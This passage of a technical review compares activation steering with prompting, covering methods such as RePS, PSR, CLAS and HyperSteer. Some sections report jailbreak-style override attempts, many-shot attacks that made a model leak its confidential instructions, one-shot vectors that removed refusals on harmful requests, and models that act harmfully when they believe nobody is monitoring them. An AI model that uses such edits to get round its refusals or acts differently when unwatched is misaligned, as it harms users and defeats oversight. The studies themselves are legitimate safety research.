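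Prompting performed best in every setting on AxBench concepts. A second test used 20 rules about form, such as writing only in capital letters or including exclamation marks. The model had to avoid doing what each rule described, and small programs checked whether it succeeded. Wu, Yu and colleagues ran this test with plain requests and with requests in which the user told the model to ignore its restrictions.

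| Test | Model | Prompt before the request | Prompt after the request | Imitation vector | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts | 12B | 1.297 | – | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| AxBench concepts | 27B | 1.258 | – | 0.940 | 1.031 |
| Rules, plain requests | 12B | 0.769 | 0.815 | 1.041 | 1.104 |
| Rules, plain requests | 27B | 0.774 | 0.815 | 0.969 | 0.960 |
| Rules, user tries to override | 12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.728 | 0.870 |
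| Rules, user tries to override | 27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.700 | 0.734 |

When users tried to override the restriction, the RePS vector scored 0.870 against 0.427 for the better prompt on the 12B model, and 0.734 against 0.275 on the 27B model. The vector was already ahead on the same rules with plain requests, so the drop in score from plain requests to override attempts is a fairer measure of robustness. The RePS vector lost 21% of its score on the 12B model and 24% on the 27B model, while the prompt placed before the request lost 44% and 64%.

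The imitation vector also held up much better than either prompt, so most of the robustness seems to come from editing activations, with preference training adding a smaller amount. This makes sense because a vector adds no instruction to the input that a user could cancel. Wu, Yu and colleagues also observe that models become easier to override as they get better at following instructions, which is the same skill that makes prompting so effective in AxBench.

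Another kind of attack fills the input with up to 200 invented exchanges in which an assistant breaks the rule. On Gemma-3-12B, the vector did much better than a prompt placed before these exchanges and about as well as one placed after them. However, with the prompt placed after them, the model often repeated its confidential instructions to the user.

Though robust, the suppression was far from complete. It scored only 0.734 out of 2, and results varied widely between rules. The vectors worked well against emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular language, but poorly against the passive voice, the past tense and double line breaks. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that the first group differs more from the model's normal writing, so the training examples carry a clearer signal. When a user asked for gift-wrapping instructions in capitals, the steered Gemma-3-12B promised to use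 "all capital letters" but wrote the instructions in sentence case.

The attacks also targeted written instructions. These experiments didn't test whether a determined user who knew about the vector could find wording that produces the concept despite it.

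## Training a vector to reproduce the effect of a prompt

A prompted model gives much more information to train on than a preference pair, which gives only one comparison between two whole responses. The prompted model's activations differ from those of the unprompted model at every layer and token. In May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte used these differences as training targets in a method they call Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). Its best version scores higher than prompting on AxBench, which few activation methods do.

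### What a prompt adds to each token

Each training example starts with a response to a steering prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte run the model over this response twice, once after the steering prompt and once after the plain request, and subtract the activations:

Δᵢ = hᵢ (after the steering prompt) − hᵢ (after the plain request)

The response is the same in both runs, so the difference Δᵢ at token i comes entirely from the steering prompt. Adding Δᵢ at each token i of the plain run would reproduce the prompted activations exactly. In this sense, a prompt is a form of activation steering with a different vector at each token. The goal of PSR is a simpler edit that approximates Δᵢ and also works on new requests.

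One constant vector could replace the prompt if two assumptions held:

1. All the differences point in one direction, so Δᵢ = cᵢz for a single vector z.
2. The strength cᵢ is the same at every token.

Suppose a prompt for sycophancy moves the token "agree" from (3, 1) to (6, 5) and the token "the" from (1, 2) to (1.06, 2.08). Both differences lie along z = (0.6, 0.8), so the first assumption holds, but their strengths are 5 and 0.1. A constant vector with the average strength, 2.55, would push "agree" about half as far as the prompt does and "the" about 25 times as far.

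Real prompts behave more like this example than like a constant vector. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sycophancy prompt had its strongest effects at sentence boundaries and at what Heyman and Vandeputte call branching points, where the response could turn towards flattery or away from it. They found similarly uneven effects with other traits and models.

The effect also varies across layers. In some layers, the prompt added almost nothing new except at the first few tokens of the question. These layers alternated with active ones. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier researchers had found best for steering was the last active layer or the one just after it. By that point, most of the prompt's effect is already in the activations.

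### A strength for each token

PSR keeps the first assumption and relaxes the second. It calculates the strength from the token's own activation:

hᵢ → hᵢ + α × ReLU(hᵢ·w + b) × z

Training determines the vectors w and z and the number b, while the user can set the steering factor α. In the example, w = (2, −1) and b = 0 give "agree" a strength of 5 and "the" a strength of 0, which nearly reproduces the prompt's effect.

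A token's activation should indicate the strength, because in attention, how much information a token takes from the prompt depends on how well its activation matches the prompt's tokens.

Unlike ReFT-r1, PSR uses separate vectors for detecting and steering, and it keeps the token-specific strength when it generates text. The single-layer version edits one layer. The all-layer version has a separate w, b and z for each layer, all trained together.

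Heyman and Vandeputte compare two training objectives. **Activation matching** minimises the mean squared error between the edited activations and the prompted ones, in the edited layer and all later layers. **Likelihood training**, which is also used for the supervised steering vector, makes the response more probable without trying to match the activations in between.

Activation matching provides a far more detailed training signal than likelihood training. A 100-token response gives likelihood training 100 correct tokens to match, while activation matching has a target of thousands of numbers for each token at each layer. However, activation matching trains the vector to reproduce every change the prompt makes to the activations, including changes that don't affect the output. If a single direction can't reproduce those changes, likelihood training may still produce a vector that leads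 to the right words in another way.

### Personas at equal coherence

The persona test uses the data pipeline from earlier work on persona vectors (directions for character traits). It covers evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 test questions for each. Language models grade every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

Stronger edits make responses less coherent, so Heyman and Vandeputte adjust each method's steering factor until its responses are as coherent on average as the prompted ones. The table shows the trait scores at those settings. All the vectors except the mean difference come from activation matching.

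| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

All-layer PSR outperforms prompting on all three models, by 12 points on Qwen and about one point on the Llama models. The Llama lead is too small to mean much with three traits and 20 questions each.

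Varying the steering strength by token adds 9 to 25 points when only one layer is edited. When every layer is edited, the effect ranges from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 5. Most of the improvement over a single vector therefore comes from editing every layer, which also works with constant vectors.

A measurement of the activations helps explain this. Heyman and Vandeputte divide the distance between the steered and prompted activations by the size of the prompt's effect, so a value of 1 is no better than leaving the model unsteered. For single-layer edits, this ratio is above 1 at the edited layer but falls below 1 in later layers. The model apparently redistributes the uniform edit so that it falls more on the tokens the prompt would have affected.

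From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, all-layer PSR matches the activations produced by a sycophancy prompt more closely than a differently worded prompt for the same trait does. But at any given layer, the PSR vectors have little similarity to the constant vectors, even where both methods reproduce the prompted activations well. So we can't assume that either vector shows how the prompt works at that layer.

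### Above prompting on AxBench, at a price

For AxBench, Heyman and Vandeputte train on the usual 72 positive responses per concept. The table gives overall scores at layer 20 of the two Gemma-2 models.

| Method | Training | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, one layer | likelihood | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Constant vector, one layer | activations | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| PSR, one layer | likelihood | 0.618 | 0.667 |
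| PSR, one layer | activations | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | likelihood | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, all layers | likelihood | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| PSR, all layers | activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |

All-layer PSR with activation matching beats prompting on both models. The prompting scores are the original AxBench figures, but reusing them doesn't explain the lead, because prompting scores slightly lower in Heyman and Vandeputte's breakdown by grade (0.720 and 1.054). HyperSteer, a network that generates steering vectors from concept descriptions, also scores slightly higher than prompting, with 0.742 and 1.091.

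Even the best single-layer version reaches only about 84% of the prompting score on each model, and the best objective differs between models. On the 9B model, activation matching raises the constant vector's score from 0.633 to 0.903, about the same as the RePS vector's 0.892, without using preference pairs. On the 2B model, it lowers the score from 0.504 to 0.311. Heyman and Vandeputte don't explain the difference, so a developer would have to try both objectives.

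All-layer PSR's lead over prompting comes from answers that contain more of the concept, though they also contain less of what the user asked for. On the 2B model, it raises the concept grade from 0.719 to 1.064 but lowers the relevance grade from 1.760 to 1.427. Both changes are smaller on the 9B model, where the concept grade rises from 1.055 to 1.202 and the relevance grade falls from 1.858 to 1.743. Fluency hardly changes on either model.

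Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in an independent test. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* evaluated 23 methods, including both versions of PSR, on the same two Gemma models. It used new training data generated with DeepSeek-V3.2 and measured side effects on knowledge, reasoning, safety and text quality. On the 9B model, all-layer PSR raised the concept grade by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average normalised degradation of 0.12 across the side effects. Every activation method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. All-layer PSR is therefore useful when a prompt doesn't express a concept strongly enough and some side effects are acceptable.

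### Format instructions and their arguments

IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "answer in capital letters" or "don't use commas". Heyman and Vandeputte train an intervention for each type of instruction, then leave the instruction out of the request. They fix the steering factor at 1 instead of tuning it. The table shows the percentage of responses that follow the missing instruction. All the vectors use likelihood training.

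| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompt and one-layer PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Here steering works moderately well with token-specific strength but fails without it. This makes sense for a rule such as putting the whole response in quotation marks, which requires action only at the first and last tokens. Constant vectors failed in much the same way on SteerEval's exact wordings.

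Part of the jump may come from scale, though. PSR multiplies w by an activation with a large norm, so a small change in w produces a large edit, while a constant vector trained at a factor of 1 must itself become large during training. Wu, Yu and colleagues solved that problem by sampling larger factors. Their imitation vector scored 0.788 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, above the 0.667 of single-layer PSR with likelihood training. Nobody has tried factor sampling on IFEval.

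On Gemma-2-9B, prompting reaches 85.7% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the best PSR version. The PSR responses are also less coherent, scoring 82.3 against 94.8 for prompting. Activation matching keeps the responses coherent, at 95.1, with an accuracy of 71.3%. On the other three models, however, responses follow fewer instructions with activation matching than with likelihood training. For several types of instruction, the activation-matching error barely fell during training, which suggests that the prompt's effect doesn't lie along a single direction.

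Five of the twelve format types have a further problem because they take an argument. For example, "include two sections" and "include three sections" belong to the same type and share one intervention, which can make sections more likely but has no input for the number. The request no longer mentions the number either, so the model has no information about how many sections to include. Training a separate vector for every number would work in principle, but each vector would need a new training set.

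Without these five types, all-layer PSR beats prompting on three of the four models, with 77.6% against 67.8% on Gemma-2-2B, for example. On Gemma-2-9B it still scores lower than prompting, with 78.1% against 85.4%. Missing arguments therefore explain only part of the gap on the model that follows prompts best.

Combining the two methods restores the specific number, because the prompt can state it while the vector strengthens the general behaviour. Adding single-layer PSR to the prompt raised accuracy by 7 points on Gemma-2-9B and by 16 to 24 points on the other models. Coherence fell by 0.2 points on Gemma-2-9B and by 2 to 6 points on the others. Nearly every other vector that Heyman and Vandeputte added to the prompt also helped. They didn't test a repeated or reworded instruction, which might have produced some of the same gain more simply. Still, anyone who can edit activations can usually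 also write a prompt, so the combination is more practical than either method alone.

### Why longer prompts are harder to copy

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, study mathematically when steering can reproduce the effect of a prompt. They consider a single attention head, whose output is a weighted average of the values of earlier tokens. A prompt adds new tokens to that average, whereas steering can only change the tokens already there.

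Suppose a later token attends to an existing token with weight 3 and value 2, and to a one-token prompt with weight 1 and value 10. If we remove the prompt and edit the existing token to have weight 4 and value (3 × 2 + 1 × 10)/4 = 4, the head's output stays the same. This edit is possible if the head allows a token's weight to change without changing its value.

But another token that attends to both with weight 1 would need the value (2 + 10)/2 = 6. The edited token has the same value for every token that attends to it, so the match holds only for tokens that divide their attention between the two in the same proportion. Each additional prompt token adds another proportion that has to stay fixed. Zhu and Zhu found that the mismatch tended to grow with prompt length in OLMo 3 7B.

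PSR avoids part of this difficulty because it edits the tokens that attend to the prompt. It changes each token by its own amount, but along a single direction per layer. The theory also holds the other activations fixed and covers one layer at a time, so it doesn't show that a vector and a prompt would produce the same text.

In practice, a full match may be unnecessary. Zhu and Zhu steered four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with ordinary vectors, starting at the last token of the request and stopping after one or five tokens. This often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, and it even affected the format of final answers that came after reasoning. Early steering can have a lasting effect because the model generates each token based on the ones before it, just as a response that opens with "Sorry" tends to continue as a refusal.

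### How a student can beat the prompt it imitates

A vector that perfectly reproduced a prompt's effect would score the same as the prompt. All-layer PSR sometimes scores higher than the prompt, probably because it is trained on responses that are better than the model's average prompted response.

For personas and format instructions, filtering produces the better responses. Heyman and Vandeputte sample 1,000 prompted responses from the model for each trait, then discard those that a judge scores below 50 out of 100 for the trait or for coherence. On IFEval, a program rejects responses that don't follow the instruction.

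The AxBench responses are unfiltered, but a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote them. The target activations still come from Gemma as it processes the steering prompt followed by GPT-4o-mini's text. In effect, PSR learns how Gemma processes a good answer when the prompt specifies what the answer should contain.

The student also has an adjustable strength. Heyman and Vandeputte tuned the steering factor on the persona test and AxBench, so they could make the effect stronger than the prompt's. They kept the factor fixed on IFEval, where PSR compares least well, though this may be a coincidence because the tasks are so different. Training the same intervention on unfiltered responses, or testing it on AxBench with a factor of 1, would show how much each advantage contributes, but they report neither experiment.

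### Learning only the strength

PSR learns the direction and the strength together from written responses. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, a paper first posted in April 2026, take the direction from cheaper labels and learn only the strength. Their method, CLAS, applies this edit at every layer:

h → h + (c·h + c₀) d

The direction d comes from 50 to 200 prompts with yes-or-no labels. In the programming task, half the prompts ask for a solution in C++ and half in Python. A classifier learns to distinguish the two groups using the activation at the last token, and its most informative direction becomes d. The vector c and the number c₀ then come from 10 examples, each pairing a request with a suitable completion, such as a problem that names no language with a solution in C++. Some completions came from existing datasets,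 and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the rest.

Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation, positive sentiment and refusal, with 50 test prompts each. The table shows average accuracy in percent. LoRA and ReFT learned from the same 10 completions but didn't use the labelled prompts.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
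| CLAS | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Same directions, best fixed strength | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Same directions, learned fixed strength per layer | 36.1 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| CLAS with random directions | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 56.8 | 71.7 | 75.5 | 71.0 |
| ReFT, rank 1 | 59.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 77.2 |

This is cleaner evidence for varying the strength than the PSR experiments, because the first three rows use the same directions. CLAS beats the best fixed strength by 8 to 21 points, and because that strength was found by searching over values, the gap can't be explained by the constant edit being too small. The benefit depends on the task. A fixed strength did about as well for positive sentiment and ornate vocabulary, but for step-by-step arithmetic CLAS scored 76% and the fixed strength scored 42%.

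Varying the strength also allows new kinds of control. Hsu and colleagues asked for a structured output containing two edited versions of a document and one exact copy. Using one sentiment direction per layer, CLAS made the first version negative and the second positive, and left the copy almost unchanged. A fixed strength could not do this because its sign stays the same throughout the response.

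CLAS's lead over fine-tuning is less secure. LoRA and ReFT failed almost completely at one of the 11 tasks, answering harmful requests. Without that task, CLAS scores 83.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and LoRA scores 82.9%, and both fine-tuning methods beat CLAS on Llama-3.2-1B.

The labelled prompts clearly help, since replacing the learned directions with random ones lowers performance by 12 to 22 points. But on Qwen, CLAS with random directions still beats the learned directions at their best fixed strength, so much of the control must come from c, which has thousands of adjustable numbers at every layer and is trained on the completions. Hsu and colleagues stress that d still detects the concept reliably, with an average accuracy of 96% on Qwen. That makes d useful for monitoring, but inspecting it reveals only part of what the edit does.

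On Qwen, a prompt that simply states the task averages 80% across the 11 tasks, compared with 86% for CLAS. CLAS's lead comes entirely from the two safety tasks. Prompting gets the model to answer harmful requests 13% of the time and to refuse toxic ones 68% of the time, compared with 88% and 97% for CLAS. On the other nine tasks, the prompt averages 89% and CLAS 85%. The pattern is the same on Llama-3.2-1B, where the prompt averages 57% and CLAS 55% on those nine tasks.

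Zhu and Zhu found a similar division on newer models. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting a mathematical answer in a box, which the models tend to do anyway. Steering gave more control over safety and over writing the answer in plain text, which goes against that habit.

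## How many labels are needed, and which ones

AxBench trains ReFT-r1 on 144 labelled examples per concept, and Wu and colleagues also tested whether it needs that many. For ten concepts, they trained it on sets of 6, 12, 24, 48, 72, 96, 120 and 144 examples and averaged the results over three random seeds. The smallest set had three positive and three negative examples.

### From 6 examples to 144

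Wu and colleagues published the results only as a plot. In the earlier layers, detection and steering both improved with more examples. On Gemma-2-9B, the trend for detection was less clear. Both scores levelled off above an unspecified number of examples, so Wu and colleagues suggest that training could use even fewer examples.

The levelling off may occur because the remaining errors are systematic, such as the teacher model's style, and adding more responses of the same kind doesn't remove them. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so going from 6 to 24 halves it, and halving it again takes 96. This arithmetic applies better to DiffMean than to ReFT-r1, which doesn't compute an average.

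Other methods also needed few examples. For example, Subramani and colleagues used ten reviews per class for their sentiment vectors, and CLAS used ten completions in addition to the labelled prompts.

A smaller training set saves almost no money, since even 144 examples cost less than a cent. Choosing the steering factor takes more model calls than writing the examples, so it is the better place to cut costs.

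Adding examples also brought minimal gains when Wu, Yu and colleagues tried it. They trained a vector, looked for instructions on which it steered badly, had a language model analyse those failures, and then generated further training examples to address them. This took considerable extra computation.

Factor sampling and better tuning made a far larger difference to the vectors trained by imitation, without any new examples. Wu, Yu and colleagues chose the training settings by steering score on only three concepts, then used those settings for all the others. Using a few labels for tuning can therefore help more than adding many training examples.

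### A vector from one example

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) reduced the training set to a single input. Dunefsky explains why in the blog post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* DiffMean requires two contrasting sets of texts, which nobody can collect if a model behaves harmfully only on a few unknown inputs.

The method takes one prompt x and one target text y, and searches for the vector v that changes the probability of y:

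promotion: maximise log P(y | x; h ← h + v)

suppression: maximise log(1 − P(y | x; h ← h + v))

A mixed version promotes one text and suppresses another. Subramani and colleagues had used promotion to make GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence. Dunefsky and Cohan tested whether the resulting vector also works on other inputs.

Dunefsky and Cohan ran their first test on Poser, a collection of 24 models that choose between a harmful and a harmless action in fictional scenarios. Half of the models choose the harmful action when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. They took one of these models and trained each vector on a single prompt to which the model responded harmlessly.

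Adding the best vector switched about 93% of the model's harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it switched about 83% of the harmful choices to harmless ones. Adding the vector also had the unwanted effect of reversing about 16% of the choices that were already harmful. Poser had tested a mean-difference vector built from harmless prompts, and both adding and subtracting it led to harmful choices.

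These figures come from the best of several vectors, so they are somewhat optimistic, but the median vector among the longest ones also did well. The task is also easier than AxBench's because the model only has to answer A or B.

In the second test, the vectors had to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Dunefsky and Cohan trained 24 vectors for Gemma-2-2B, each on one example and all with the same settings. The results depended heavily on the choice of example. The best vector worked on nearly all the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, but only three of the 24 worked on more than 70%.

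Only one vector was trained for Llama-3.1-8B, and its strength was adjusted based on the model's answers to a handful of validation prompts. The vector worked on about 93% of the test requests. Checking a vector on a few more examples seems to remove much of the risk of getting a bad one, but it means the method needs more than one example in practice.

The third test shows how little a single target text specifies. When an experimenter starts Gemma's answer with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and the correct answer. The steering vectors removed the phrase, but the model still switched to the correct answer, now without acknowledging the switch. A mean-difference vector produced the same result, so the single example wasn't the only cause.

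Dunefsky came to doubt that this was a failure. A base model (one without instruction training) gave a much lower probability to text that kept up the falsehood than to text that switched abruptly to the truth. Keeping up the falsehood may be less natural for the model.

Vectors trained on different examples had very low cosine similarity, but for the refusal vectors, moving in a straight line from one to another didn't increase the training loss. Many directions therefore fit the same example, and some of them also change behavior unrelated to it. A later post, *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, describes a vector that also made harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions more likely.

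Even one example helps, however. MELBO, which searches for influential vectors without labels, also found vectors that stop refusals, but its developers had to look through 32 vectors to find two. Chat models have already learned to refuse, though, so these results don't show that one response about the Golden Gate Bridge would be enough to steer a model towards talking about the bridge.

### Labels that only choose a feature

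Labels can also be used to choose an existing direction. In AxBench, choosing SAE features by how well they classified the labelled texts improved detection but not steering.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, choose features by their effect on the model's output instead. They start with the tokens that a feature's direction promotes most when they compare it directly with the model's vocabulary vectors, skipping the layers in between. They then calculate two scores:

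- The **input score** measures how well these tokens match the text on which the feature is active.
- The **output score** measures how well they match what the model writes when an experimenter amplifies the feature.

For example, a feature might activate whenever a text mentions a bridge, and its direction might promote the token "bridge". Such a feature has a high input score. If amplifying it doesn't make the model write about bridges, it has a low output score and is a poor choice for steering. Calculating the output score requires running the model with the feature amplified, but no labelled responses.

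*SAEs Are Good for Steering* concludes that features with high output scores steer much better, while those with high input scores are relatively ineffective even when they look relevant to the concept. Features rarely score high on both. This would explain AxBench's result, because selecting by classification accuracy picks features that respond to the right input.

Arad and colleagues found that discarding features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, their approach scored 0.546 overall on AxBench, compared with 0.191 for the original SAE baseline, 0.322 for DiffMean and 0.630 for ReFT-r1.

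The comparison with 0.191 is fair only if both averages cover the same concepts. Since AxBench's concepts are descriptions of SAE features, discarding a feature can also discard its concept. The remaining concepts would then be easier to steer.

The output score is probably not the best measure either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* ranks features by how much amplifying them changes the model's next-token probabilities. Choosing features this way improved steering by 52.5% over the output score across three models. The same paper found only a weak rank correlation (about 0.3) between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it steers.

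Labels can still help if they are used to select features more effectively. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision both to select SAE features and to write new descriptions of them, and came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. So the original SAE's low score seems to come partly from poor feature descriptions and selection.

Picking only the features with the highest statistical scores also leaves out useful ones. An SAE can split one concept into several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that features pointing in a similar direction to a trained probe tend to steer about equally well. Keeping a fixed number of top-ranked features may therefore include some parts of the concept and miss others.

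### No labels for the new concept

Someone who has already trained vectors for thousands of concepts can try to predict a new concept's vector from its description. In an appendix to AxBench, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to output a concept's ReFT-r1 vector when given its description. On concepts missing from the training data, the predicted vectors scored 0.415 for steering on the 2B model and 0.466 on the 9B model, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for vectors trained on examples of those concepts. The predicted vectors were almost as good at detecting concepts, with an AUROC of at least 0.945 on both models.

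*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains such a network on the steered model's output. The network is a hypernetwork, meaning that its output becomes part of another network's computation. It starts as a copy of Gemma with the last few layers removed. The copy takes the concept's description as input, and a small extra network turns its final activation into a steering vector. Sun and colleagues add this vector to the original, frozen Gemma and train the hypernetwork to make Gemma more likely to produce GPT-4o-mini's example responses.

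They built three versions. The first takes only the description as input, so it gives each concept one fixed vector. The second also takes the user's request. The third takes the description and attends to the activations that the request produces in the steered model. The last two versions therefore produce a different vector for each request.

The table separates concepts that were in the training data from concepts that were not. The test requests were new for both groups. All scores are for layer 20.

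| Method | 2B, training concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, training concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and request | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

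The best version matches prompting only on concepts from its training data. On new concepts, it reaches 80% of the prompting score on the 2B model and 86% on the 9B model, which is still higher than ReFT-r1's score with 144 examples of the target concept. Much of the gain comes from using the request's activations. Without them, the version that uses only the description scores 0.373 on new concepts for the 2B model, slightly below AxBench's simpler predictor.

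HyperSteer needs no examples of a new concept because it was trained on many others. Its full training set covers about 16,000 concepts with 72 responses each, or roughly 1.15 million labelled responses. Its score on new concepts rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training concepts was multiplied by a given factor, so each further gain of that size requires more data than the last.

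At AxBench's prices, those responses cost less than $70, and 72 responses for a new concept would cost less than half a cent, so the main saving is in training. Sun and colleagues calculate that training one ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion arithmetic operations. HyperSteer takes more than that per concept when it is trained on only a few concepts, but according to their fitted curve it breaks even at about 280 concepts and eventually takes only about 88 trillion operations per concept. However, the largest version of HyperSteer has about as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B itself, and it has to be stored and run.

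The new concepts may also closely resemble the training concepts. Both come from the same kind of automatic feature descriptions, and lists of these descriptions contain many near-duplicates. In AxBench's list of 16,000, Wu and colleagues point out a cluster with separate entries for error messages related to file operations, terms related to programming errors, and error messages in server code. A network trained on two of these has already learned much of what it needs for the third. The results are weaker evidence of how well the network would handle an unfamiliar kind of concept, such as a company's house style.

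Labels collected for one model can also help steer another. Wu and colleagues trained vectors for the same concepts on Gemma-2 2B and 9B, then learned an affine map from one set to the other. On concepts not used to fit the map, vectors transferred from the 9B model scored 0.444 on the 2B model, and vectors transferred the other way scored 0.541. Both scores are about 86% of what ReFT-r1 achieves when trained directly on the target model. LoRA scores higher at the same layers (0.641 on 2B and 0.602 on 9B), although Wu and colleagues state that the transferred vectors outperform fine-tuning.

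### Wrong labels and better ones

Random mistakes in the labels should do limited damage to DiffMean. In the earlier example, DiffMean recovers 0.06d + s, where d is the concept difference and s is the style difference. If a random quarter of the positive responses failed to mention the bridge, it would recover 0.045d + s. The concept part would still point the same way, but the style part would be a third larger relative to it. More examples would reduce the random noise but would not restore the original ratio.

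Systematic faults in the data are more serious, as Xenos and colleagues showed with their planted topic. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) also found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that, for some concepts, spurious biases substantially affect how well a vector works on each input.

The choice of instructions may matter too. AxBench's scores differ considerably between text, code and math concepts, and Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect this is because the training instructions are specialised while the test instructions are general.

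In a preliminary experiment, Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on responses from GPT-4o-mini and, separately, on responses that Gemma-2-2B wrote itself when prompted. They tried Gemma's own responses because GPT-4o-mini's are often improbable for Gemma, which might make them hard to learn from. Steering worked better with GPT-4o-mini's responses. They suggest that Gemma's responses may have been worse, or that the judge, also GPT-4o-mini, may give higher scores to text from its own model. Testing with a different judge could have distinguished between these explanations.

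AxBench, the RePS paper and HyperSteer don't test the effect of deliberately wrong labels or compare their generated examples with human-written ones or with labels for individual tokens. Sun and colleagues name data from people as a priority for future work. People reviewed SteerEval's examples, but Xu and colleagues didn't train on the unreviewed version for comparison. These benchmarks therefore don't show whether, or how much, fuller supervision helps.

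A small experiment could test directly whether coarse labels limit DiffMean. Annotators could mark the tokens that express the concept in the 72 positive responses for each of a few dozen AxBench concepts, and experimenters could then compute DiffMean from those tokens alone. If the score rose well above 0.239, coarse labels would be a large part of the problem. If it barely changed, the limit would be the use of a single fixed vector, and better labels would not help much.

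## Side effects, and failure on new inputs

A label for the Golden Gate Bridge records only whether a response mentions the bridge, not whether the model can still do arithmetic, recall facts or refuse the requests it should. If two vectors make the 72 training responses equally likely but one also ruins the model's long division, training by imitation gives both the same loss, because none of the responses contains long division.

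Training on the responses protects some of the model's abilities, because the responses are fluent and mostly on topic. A vector that broke the model's grammar would make them less likely and raise the loss. DiffMean lacks this protection because its formula uses only activations from the unsteered model. Preference pairs add little protection, since both responses in a pair are competent answers to the same ordinary request.

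Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, define specificity as the extent to which an intervention changes only the intended property. They point out that AxBench can't measure it well, because it requires the concept to appear even where the result makes no sense.

### Learning the strength together with the direction

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* jointly trains the steering factor α and the direction v in the edit h + αv, replacing the usual search over 14 factors per concept.

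The difficulty is that α and v multiply each other, so the effect of changing one depends on the size of the other. One training step changes the edit by

Δ(αv) = Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

If a training step moves each coordinate of v by 0.04, each coordinate of the edit moves by 0.04 when the factor α is 1 and by 4 when α is 100. Learning is slow if α is small and unstable if it is very large. On Qwen2.5-32B, imitation vectors trained with factors sampled between 60 and 600 scored only about 0.41 on AxBench, compared with 0.80 for factors between 20 and 200.

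*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* derives how these sizes should change with the model's width n, the number of coordinates in an activation. It assumes the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients so that each parameter moves by roughly its learning rate at every step. For all three terms above to stay useful as n grows, the product of the learning rates for α and v must stay constant. The paper makes the rate for α proportional to √n and the rate for v proportional to 1/√n, and scales the starting values in the same way. With n = 2,500, the coordinates of v start at around 0.02, which gives v a length of about 1, and α starts at 50β, where β is a constant the experimenters choose.

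The theory determines how β and the learning rates scale but not their values, so the experimenters still had to search for them. In a test on ten concepts per model, the best results required a β above 1 and a higher learning rate for α than for v. After one such search for a given model and layer, training sets a separate strength for each new vector.

The paper estimates that this search takes up to 768 extra training runs, which are offset after about 55 vectors because nobody has to try 14 factors on each one. That calculation assumes training a vector takes no longer than testing one factor. Training does take longer, so the break-even point is probably higher.

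### Editing four tokens instead of all of them

The second change is that the paper's prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV) edits only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Steering methods usually edit every token of the request and the response. In Gemma, those four tokens are all part of the formatting around the request, so PrOSV edits none of the user's words.

The edit can still influence the whole response, because attention carries its effect to later tokens. The model also predicts the first token of its response from the last token of the prompt, so editing that prompt token directly affects how the response begins.

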